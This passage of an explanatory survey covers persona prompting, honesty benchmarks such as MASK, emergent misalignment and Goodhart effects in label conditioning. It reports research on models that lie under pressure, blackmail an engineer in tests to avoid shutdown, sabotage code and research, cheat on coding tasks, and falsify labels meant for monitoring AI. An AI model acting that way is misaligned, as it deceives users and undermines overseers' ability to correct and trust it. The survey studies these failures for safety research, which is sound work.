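Carlini also took chess puzzles and replaced the moves leading to each position with a legal but absurd sequence that ended in the same position. The model then solved only about half as many puzzles. Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred from the absurd moves that the players were weak, or that the strange sequence may have made it lose track of where the pieces stood. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

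### Expert personas on factual questions

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested Vicuna-13B, an open model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They asked it to answer as if it were an expert in the question's subject, in a related subject or in an unrelated one. The model did better as an expert in the right field than as an expert in the wrong one. But as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*, the study had no condition without a persona, so the result could mean that the right persona helps or that the wrong one hurts.

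Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) included that condition in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 personas on 2,410 MMLU questions. Of the personas, 112 were occupations and the rest were mostly relationships such as "mother" or "friend". The nine models were open and instruction-tuned, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. No persona was significantly better than using no persona, and some were worse. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, were insensitive to all 162 personas.

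Matching the persona to the question raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points (a coefficient of 0.004). A lawyer persona, for example, was slightly more accurate on law than a doctor persona. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than giving it a persona.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably if they chose the best persona for each question after seeing the results. Chance alone would produce such a rise, so it doesn't show that the right persona brings out hidden skill. If a model answers a question correctly under a random 5% of personas, it will almost certainly answer correctly under at least one of 162. A real effect should be predictable, but the methods they trained to predict the best persona were mostly only marginally better than picking one at random.

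Luz de Araujo and colleagues found somewhat more benefit. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions, covering factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. They used fixed personas such as "an expert in biology", and also had another model write personas to suit each question at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization.

Accuracy improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with experts at the middle level of detail, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with the most detailed experts got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Across all models, the more detailed experts gave a significant gain, but the fixed and broad ones did not.

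That difference may have little to do with expertise. The other model had to identify the question's topic to name an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", so the persona also contained a hint. A fairer test would add the same hint without mentioning an expert.

Irrelevant persona details often affected accuracy as much as relevant ones. Telling a model its name or favourite colour significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, with drops of up to almost 30 percentage points. These figures use the worst of twelve names or six colours, so they exaggerate the typical effect. Still, a small gain from an expert persona is weak evidence that the persona made the model more competent if an irrelevant name can change the score on the same task by as much.

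### What an expert persona does change

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that personas mainly affect the manner of an answer. It compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions, with 38 expert roles and language models as judges. Overall quality hardly differed. The expert roles made answers seem more expert, structured and professional, but less readable and less direct. They worked best for advice in medicine and psychology, where a professional manner may be part of what people want.

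*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert prompts consistently help on tests of safety and human preferences, and consistently hurt on tests of stored knowledge such as MMLU. The claim about knowledge is stronger than the earlier evidence supports. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert prompts helped or did no harm on history questions in every model, but tended to hurt on physics and engineering questions, so the difference between knowledge and other tasks does not explain all of the variation.

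*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers to the same task with and without a persona. It considers both possible gains, such as greater depth, and drawbacks, such as unsupported detail about the real world. A model might produce such detail if it has learned how experts sound but lacks the facts. An answer that sounds more expert without being more accurate is worse for readers who judge reliability by tone, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas may inflate users' trust.

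### Why a trained assistant gains so little

A cue about the author can help only if the model would otherwise have written like someone less skilled. That was true of Codex, which by default wrote worse code than it could. Instruction training changes the default, since developers reward correct and helpful answers whether or not the prompt mentions an expert.

In the earlier example of careful and careless authors, an imperfect label raised accuracy by eight points. Suppose instruction training has already made the model answer like a careful author 95% of the time. Its accuracy without a label is then 88%, so the same label adds only about 1.5 points, and even a perfect label could add only two.

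This explanation fits the small effects that Zheng and colleagues measured, but they tested only instruction-trained models. A better test would be to run the same personas on a model before and after that training. If the explanation is right, the personas should improve performance more before the training than after it.

Another reason may be the wording of the cue. Little ordinary text consists of "You are a lawyer" followed by a lawyer's best work, so the phrase may be weak evidence of skill even for a model that has had no further training after pretraining. It may be much better evidence of vocabulary and tone, which vary with profession in nearly every sentence. Describing the author also can't supply a fact the model never learned. These limits are clearest on multiple-choice tests, where an expert's style doesn't raise the score.

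### Can a model act less able than it is?

If a model can adopt the skill of an inferred author, it should also be able to imitate someone less skilled. Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna choose between two slot machines ten times, seeing the reward after each choice. In different runs, they asked it to imagine being 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20 years old. The older personas earned more, explored less and relied more on the machine that had paid better. From 20 to 60, age had no significant effect on rewards. These results all agree in direction with research on people.

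It is less clear whether the model played a convincing four-year-old. The study compared general trends with the psychological literature, and a persona can earn less just by choosing more erratically. A good imitation would make the same mistakes as children, about as often.

On school-like questions, models only partly imitate a persona's level of education. Luz de Araujo and colleagues prompted models with personas at six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate level. Each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points from bottom to top. Real people at those two levels would differ by far more on university-level chemistry or calculus. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order on more than half of the tasks, but the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly did not.

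The prompts did not ask for realistic mistakes, so a model could have treated the persona as a matter of style and still tried to answer correctly. Training that rewards correct answers would encourage this. The result therefore shows what a short persona does by default, and a model might imitate better if asked to predict a particular person's wrong answers. That is harder than it sounds because the model, like the actress in Yudkowsky's example, has to know which errors the character would make. Chess models such as Maia can do this because their training data pair each player's moves with a rating, but few collections of text offer anything comparable.

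### Asking for an expert and asking for more steps

Some prompts improve answers mainly by making the model write out intermediate results. "Let's think step by step" is one example, though it also resembles something a careful author might write. Each result becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model can carry out a longer calculation than it could in one go. Abreu and colleagues' model improved in this way when it wrote down an intermediate name, though the apparent author stayed the same.

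The running-total task shows how large this effect can be. When models had to process several words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without writing out its reasoning. R1, the version of that model trained to reason first, managed more than 100 steps, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Part of the gain comes from the extra training, so a prompt alone would not achieve as much. Still, no persona in the studies above had an effect close to this size.

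An expert persona can also lead to longer reasoning, because experts tend to explain themselves. Unless a test controls for this, gains from the extra steps may be mistaken for an effect of the persona itself. Salewski and colleagues avoided the problem on MMLU by reading the model's probabilities for the four answers immediately after the question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues let their models write a response and then extracted the answer, so some of their gains could have come from longer reasoning. Giving the model the same amount of reasoning with and without the persona would separate the persona's effect from that of the extra steps.

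## Does an honest persona make a language model more honest?

Language models usually produce fewer falsehoods when asked to be honest, but in the main tests they still produced many. Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour has had larger effects, though it is unclear how far the resulting character extends to new situations.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. People disagree about whether language models believe anything, so researchers use a practical definition. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. If $T$ is the true answer to a question, $B$ is the model's belief and $S$ is its statement, then the model is

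- accurate if $B = T$,
- honest if $S = B$,
- truthful if $S = T$.

A model that repeats a myth it learned as fact is honest but not truthful. Ren and colleagues call a statement a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true, so fiction and sincere mistakes don't count.

A model can become more truthful while becoming less honest. Suppose a small model has correct beliefs about 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions and always states what it believes. A larger model has correct beliefs about 95% of them but states the opposite of what it believes a fifth of the time. The small model's statements are true 60% of the time and the larger model's 77% of the time, so the larger model would score higher on a test of truthfulness even though it lies.

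### Why honesty is harder to request than skill

Honesty is harder to label than a win at chess or a working program, because text rarely shows what its author believed. Someone labelling it can usually mark only whether the author seemed honest. Suppose 80% of product reviewers are honest and 20% are paid to lie. If 80% of the honest reviews sound sincere, and 90% of the paid ones do because their writers try harder to sound that way, then only 78% of the sincere-sounding reviews are honest. A predictor conditioned on sounding sincere would produce honest reviews slightly less often than one given no label.

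Some text does reveal what its author or characters believed. Court records and retractions expose lies, and novels often give a character's thoughts alongside their words. A model can learn a lot about lying from these, but mainly about lies that someone discovered or wrote into fiction.

Even a perfect label for honest authors would not make the model honest in the sense above, because an honest author reports their own beliefs, not the model's. A model asked to predict an honest physician of 1800 should recommend bloodletting, even if it believes that bloodletting does harm. Its output will match its beliefs only if the author it predicts is honest and agrees with it about the facts.

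### TruthfulQA and the careful professor

The best-known early test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), measured truthfulness with 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin and colleagues wrote them to catch "imitative falsehoods", false answers a model gives because they are likely in its training data. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. A separate score records whether the answer is informative.

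Larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues tested, with 350 million parameters, gave true answers to 37% of questions, and the largest, with 175 billion, to 20%. A person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. When the researchers changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the format of the questions was not the problem. Part of the decline came from small models giving vague answers that contained nothing false. The smallest model gave answers that were both true and informative 14% of the time, and the largest 18%.

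Lin and colleagues also gave the largest model several prompts. The "helpful" prompt described a Professor Smith who had been told to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt gave examples of a conspiracy theorist's answers.

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions and answers (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
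| No prompt | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Helpful professor | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The professor prompt raised the share of true answers by almost 38 percentage points, but about 34 of those points came from answers that were true but uninformative. Using no prompt produced slightly more answers that were both true and informative. The professor prompt still helped, because it cut the share of answers that were informative and false from 79% to 42%, and those are the answers most likely to mislead someone. But it mainly made the model say less, whereas the conspiracy theorist prompt clearly changed what the model asserted.

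Almost any other prompt would have looked better than the default in this comparison, because Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that the largest model consistently got right with the default prompt. On the 380 questions they did not filter this way, the average truth score was 0.28 with the default prompt and 0.60 with the professor prompt, so most of the difference remains.

Some later models reversed the trend with size. Anthropic trained one to behave as though its prompt always asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among the largest versions of this model, scores on a multiple-choice form of the test rose very slowly with size, whereas they fell without that training. The models could not decline to answer, so this result is better evidence than the professor prompt that asking for honesty can change which claims a model favours.

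None of these results shows whether the models were honest. Lin and colleagues note that it would be hard to establish whether a model that gives a false answer "knows" the true one.

### What truthful writers have in common

A majority vote among writers reproduces any misconception that most of them share. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest how a model could still learn to tell truth from falsehood without labels. Reliable sources may resemble one another, for instance by writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model can then group them into a single truthful persona, even though each source is reliable only on its own subjects. When a prompt reads like one of these sources, the model continues it truthfully.

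The hypothesis implies that a model settles on a persona before it answers. To test this, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They trained a linear probe on the network's internal state just after it had read each question to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. It beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so it was not just detecting topics that Alpaca knew well. It may still have detected something about the wording, such as a false assumption in the question.

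The hypothesis also implies that training a model to be truthful about some subjects should make it truthful about others. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest and on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other collection, human judges |
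|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

The training and test questions share no facts, so the large gain on TruthfulQA looks like a change of persona. Training on ordinary trivia did not produce the gain, and training on a quarter as many true answers worked just as well, as one would expect if the persona already existed and training only had to select it. But the gain on the other collection was only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may have learned to answer "no" to that kind of question. Training on false answers had a clearer effect on the other collection, lowering the score by 23 points.

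### An experiment with invented arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues had full control over the sources in a second experiment, in which they trained a small transformer on equations. Each equation began with its author's name. Each operation symbol had a true meaning and a false one, so a symbol might truly mean addition while some authors used it for subtraction.

In the training data, three of the seven authors used all four symbols, and the other four used only three. The test was how the model would complete equations attributed to those four authors when the equations contained the symbol they had never used.

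In one version, two of the three complete authors were nearly always truthful and the other nearly always untruthful. The model then treated truthfulness as a trait of the author, giving true answers for an author who had been truthful about the other three symbols and false answers for one who had been untruthful. In the other version, each complete author was truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap between them. The model had still seen the true meaning of every symbol, but not from any consistently truthful author. It now gave false answers for the most truthful of the four test authors, because the complete author most similar to that one was wrong about the missing symbol.

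In real text, truthfulness should carry over to new topics only if truthful sources share features that a model can recognise. The experiment made such features easy to recognise because its authors had name tags and the truthful ones agreed about almost everything, whereas real experts have no tags and disagree with one another. The shared features could also be superficial. If truthful text is mostly formal, a model may learn to associate truth with formality and then treat a fraud who writes formally as a truthful source.

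Probes on the first version of the model read out the true answer with at least 92% accuracy and the false answer with at least 79%, whichever kind of author the equation named. For an unrelated operation, their accuracy was below 50%. The network apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the author. If large models do the same, an honest persona would only need to change which answer the model gives, without adding any knowledge.

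Later evidence suggests that lies have less in common than the hypothesis requires. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that detectors trained on some kinds of lie transferred poorly to others, where they barely beat a model prompted to look for lies. Truthful text might still have shared features even if lies do not, but a detector that relied on those features should have transferred better.

### Lying under pressure

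The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt in which a falsehood would serve some other aim, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, also ask two related questions.
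3. Have another language model extract the claim from each reply, and compare the claim made under pressure with the belief.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. Others privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else.

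No model that Ren and colleagues report on was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63%, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The remaining cases, counted as neither honest nor lies, were evasions, refusals or cases where the model had no consistent belief. They must make up over a quarter of Claude's results.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain some of the negative correlation, because smaller models more often gave inconsistent answers to the neutral questions, and a model without a consistent belief cannot lie by this definition. Even so, the result does not support the hope that more capable models will be more honest just because they know more.

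One objection is that a model that writes a false press release on request is playing a part, not lying. Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding obvious fiction and silly requests, and using situations where the text could plausibly deceive someone. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a question meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time. This shows that the model could recognise the falsehood, but not that it had any motive beyond following instructions.

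Ren and colleagues placed a request for an "honest and truthful" response before the original instructions. Honesty, measured as the share of cases without a lie, rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-2-13B. Adjusting the models' internal states towards those that an honesty prompt produces raised honesty by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Many lies remained with both methods. These were small models from 2023, so newer ones may respond differently.

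The surrounding text can outweigh a request for honesty, as it can outweigh a source label. Here the request was one line, while the surrounding text was a detailed scenario in which the model might work for a dishonest employer.

### Deliberately dishonest models

In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared a wider range of techniques on 32 models made to be dishonest in different ways, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. Simple methods worked best. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%. The gain was much larger than with the MASK prompts, but the models were still dishonest about a third of the time.

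The same models could often identify their own lies when asked separately. Given a lie and an honest statement, they rated the lie as more suspect 82% to 88% of the time. The truth could therefore often still be recovered from a model that did not state it, so these failures had more to do with the models' behavior than their ability.

This reading depends on whether the models believed the opposite of what they said. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that testing a lie detector requires clear examples of both honesty and deception, which are hard to obtain. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex that expresses no belief.

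Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that this problem is common. They examined seven families of publicly available models that developers had trained to deceive, and for most found only limited evidence of the hidden beliefs. The developers had usually checked that the models made false statements, but not that they believed otherwise. If the same is true of some of Anthropic's 32 models, part of the rise from 27% to 65% came from undoing a trained response, which is easier than getting a model that is lying to tell the truth.

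Cooney and colleagues built 13 better test models and verified what the models believed by reading their written reasoning. That check may not work for long. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

### When narrow training changes general behaviour

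An honesty prompt is useful mainly if a model treats honesty as part of a character that it maintains across situations. The clearest sign that models can learn something like a general character is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data has broad effects, as it did in the models trained to write insecure code.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general account that covers such cases. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Envisioning's glossary entry *Persona selection model* applies this account to insecure code. The code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on it shifts the model towards the malicious character and the rest of that character's behaviour.

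A Bayesian calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model's initial odds are 999 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to plant a security hole without mentioning it. After three examples of such code, an ideal predictor would assign the two characters about equal probability. After six, its odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. But if the user had asked for insecure code to use in a lesson, both characters would supply it, so the examples would not change the odds.

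The second half of this calculation matches an experimental result. A model that Anthropic trained to cheat at coding tasks began to misbehave in other ways too. According to *Persona selection model*, an unofficial summary, this other misbehavior disappeared when the training prompts explicitly requested cheating. Inoculation prompting relies on this effect.

The calculation leaves out other characters that could explain the same data. A careless programmer also leaves security holes, and careless programmers are much more common than malicious ones. If training shifted the model toward the careless programmer, its code would get worse but it would not become cruel or deceptive. How far bad behaviour spreads therefore depends on which characters the model could already imitate and how much probability it gave each one.

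Training a model on falsehoods does not always make it dishonest in other contexts. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually affected later behaviour in nearly the same way as training on true reasoning. The persona account can explain this, since a person who reasons badly may be perfectly sincere. Another result from the same experiment is harder to explain this way. Training on statements that contradicted the models' own knowledge led to only a little unrelated dishonesty. The post suggests that a general disposition to deceive may require an agent that keeps information private and successfully conceals it over time, which training on isolated false statements does not produce.

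### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has tried to make good character spread in the same way. In earlier tests, its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to prevent this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

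| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on ten thousand examples of the right action, in situations much like the test, made only a modest difference. Examples that also gave the reasons worked far better. To produce them, they had a model respond under extra instructions, then deleted the instructions before training on the responses, so the model learned to behave that way without being prompted. The most effective instructions in effect described an honest persona, a character that is open about its uncertainty, deeply opposed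 to deception and willing to leave final decisions to people.

The advice data were the most efficient, although they looked least like the test. In the test, the model faces a dilemma itself and can act, but in these conversations it only advises a user who faces one. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

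Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In a separate experiment, a large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results support their explanation of the original failures. They think Claude's safety training, almost all of it chat, did not cover situations where Claude acted on its own, so the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as fictional AI systems often do.

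The tests cover a broader range of conduct than MASK does. Framing someone involves deception, but blackmail doesn't have to, so a model could stop blackmailing people and still give false answers under pressure. The study does not report how the training affected lying in MASK's sense.

### Where a good character stops

Training on situations like the test reduced misbehavior on the test, but separate automated audits found no improvement in the model's general behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods, in situations far from its training. The model trained on advice also did better in the audits, which suggests that its improvement was more general.

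Even a model with a well-trained character may not show it in every situation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character that Anthropic trained. An honest persona that depends on a name does little to keep a model honest when a user or a story gives it another name.

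Lindsey, who helped develop the persona selection model, wrote in the December 2026 update that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In July 2026, Anthropic published cases of several developers' leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. These cases show that current training has not eliminated such behaviour, though they do not show how often it occurs.

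This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues. They improved model behaviour in situations unlike the training data, but only after much trial and error, and some methods, including the most obvious one, generalised badly. They also say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not think of.

### Is there more to a model than its persona?

In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully the persona explains a model's behavior. Later training might give the model goals of its own, beyond producing text that suits the Assistant. This explanation might also become less accurate as developers do more of that training, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, even if no character in the pretraining data would have done it.

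Whether an honest persona makes a model more honest depends largely on how much of the model's behaviour the persona determines. If it determines nearly all of it, selecting an honest character solves most of the problem. But if something else in the network also shapes behaviour, the character could be sincere in every conversation while the model's behaviour served an undisclosed goal. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* examines three common training methods and concludes that how well each works depends on how much of the model's behaviour the persona explains, which the theory leaves open.

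The theory is also flexible enough to fit opposite results. If training in one setting changes behaviour everywhere, the theory can explain that the training selected a new character, and if behaviour changes only in that setting, it can explain that the model learned a character who acts differently there. The theory has to specify in advance which examples count as evidence of a dishonest character and which count as mistakes or obedience if it is to be useful for predicting honesty. The insecure-code and requested-cheating results fit such a rule well, but the weak spread of dishonesty from plainly false statements does not.

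## What happens when the quality requested is rare or absent in the data?

People who condition a model on quality usually want the top of the scale, where examples are scarce. High labels are wrong more often than ordinary ones, and a request for something extraordinary can lead the model to imitate an author the user did not have in mind. Both problems are reasons to ask for more modest quality. There are no examples above the top of the scale, so the result of a request for such quality depends on how the network generalises.

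### Labels that exaggerate

Suppose the quality $V$ of texts follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A grader gives each text a label $U$, which is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected quality of a text labelled $u$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

A text labelled +3 has an expected quality of 1.5 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.6 when $\sigma = 2$. Superb texts are so much rarer than good ones that most texts labelled +3 are good texts that were graded too high. Even with the smaller error, only 1.7% of them have a true quality of 3 or more. An ideal predictor asked for +3 reproduces this mixture, so its output also averages 1.5 when $\sigma = 1$.

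A user can compensate by asking for a higher label, but the predictor then has to rely on much rarer examples. If $\sigma = 1$, the user would have to ask for +6 to get an expected quality of 3. About one text in 740 has a quality of at least 3, but only about one in 90,000 has a label of at least +6. If $\sigma = 2$, the user would have to ask for +15, and only about one text in 100 billion would have a label that high.

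Eric Neyman's post *How much do you believe your results?* gives an example in which quality and error have equal spreads, so the right correction is to halve the measured score. One reader replied that such errors hardly matter when a few items are far better than the rest. If the best item is 10 standard deviations above average, a normal error barely changes its estimated quality. How much to discount a high label therefore depends on how common real excellence is and how careful the grader was.

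### When a few errors are huge

When label errors are normally distributed, a higher label always means higher expected quality. This can change if a few labels are badly wrong. Suppose $\sigma = 1$, but one label in 1,000 is a glitch, a random number between 0 and 10 unrelated to the text.

| Label requested | Expected quality, normal errors only | Expected quality, with glitches |
|---|---|---|
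| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The labelling glitches make no visible difference among texts labelled 3 or 4, but nearly every text labelled 8 got that label through a glitch, so asking for an 8 produces average text.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the label as $U = V + X$, where $X$ is the error, and condition on the label being at least $t$. Under certain assumptions,

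$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V],$$

so an extreme request yields text no better than average. The theorem assumes that quality and error are independent and that average quality is finite. It also assumes that the error is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. (The exact condition is slightly stronger.) Finally, extreme quality must be much rarer than equally extreme error. They also prove a converse. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, then expected quality grows without limit as the request rises.

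*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into this paper, explains the difference by looking at how quality and error add up to a high label. A total of 6 can come from 3 of each, or from 6 of one and none of the other. If both follow a standard normal distribution, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely. If their probabilities instead fall off as $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, the uneven split is almost three times as likely. In that case, a high label usually comes from either great quality or a large error, and nearly always from a large error if errors have the heavier tail.

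A commenter on the post objected to the word "catastrophic", since the result is only as bad as not selecting at all. The post's authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses an old skill when it learns a new one, and agreed that under independence the result cannot be worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless and which the theorem describes, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

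### Do real scores have these errors?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to score text roughly as human raters would. For 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores from one of them, Starling 7B, were close to normally distributed. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores found only small improvements. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the scores are consistent with light tails, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors have light tails too.

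Independence is harder to defend. One commenter on the blog post pointed out that a human judge would give a high mark to a proposal containing very clever manipulation because of the manipulation. The text itself would cause this error, so the error would not behave like random noise.

Even when label errors have light tails, requesting higher labels can stop improving quality if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Labels are exactly right for texts with a quality above 1 or below −1, but have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for all the others. A very high label then almost always belongs to a middling text with a large error, because a text that really deserved it would be rarer still. Kwa and colleagues say expected quality approaches 0 as the requested label rises, but the limit is 1,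 because texts at the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high label. With either limit, higher requests soon stop helping, even though the grader is most accurate on the best texts.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-N selection in *Whether or Where?*. In this method, a program generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which is close to conditioning on a score in the top 1/N. They assume that quality has an upper limit, as accuracy does. If errors in the score are independent and normally distributed, the selected answers keep improving as N grows. If the tail of the errors falls off exactly exponentially, the answers' quality levels off, and if the errors are heavy-tailed, it returns to average. But if errors vary most for bad answers, even normal errors can make the selected answer worse than a random one.

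Real scores often have something like this last pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reports reward-model scores for 10,000 answers to each of its mathematics and programming problems. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Suppose half of all answers are right, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An answer that scores 2 is then right 69% of the time, but one that scores 4 is right only 37% of the time, and one that scores 5 only 12%.

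Outright failures seem uncommon, at least when selection is moderate. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was right less often than the average answer, and all six were on the same programming test. In one of the six, taking the program scored highest of 32 by a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Scores that look light-tailed overall can therefore still mislead on a particular task.

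These tests also cannot show what happens with harder selection. The result of best-of-N depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of the scores, so a sample of 32 answers contains little information about the top thousandth. In the glitch example, someone who checked only labels up to 4 would have had no warning about label 8.

### The cost of asking for something rare

The rarity of a request also limits how far conditioning changes a predictor. Let $E$ be the event that a text meets the request, and let $q$ be its probability. Conditioning on $E$ removes all other texts and makes each remaining one $1/q$ times as likely. A standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals

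$$\sum_{y \in E} \frac{p(y)}{q}\,\ln\frac{p(y)/q}{p(y)} = \ln\frac{1}{q}.$$

Conditioning on a label that a fraction $p$ of texts carry moves the distribution of texts by $\ln(1/p)$ nats, measured by KL divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is about 4.6 nats for the top 1% of texts and 13.8 for the top one in a million, since each extra factor of 10 adds 2.3. If the label is noisy, the distribution moves by at most $\ln(1/p)$.

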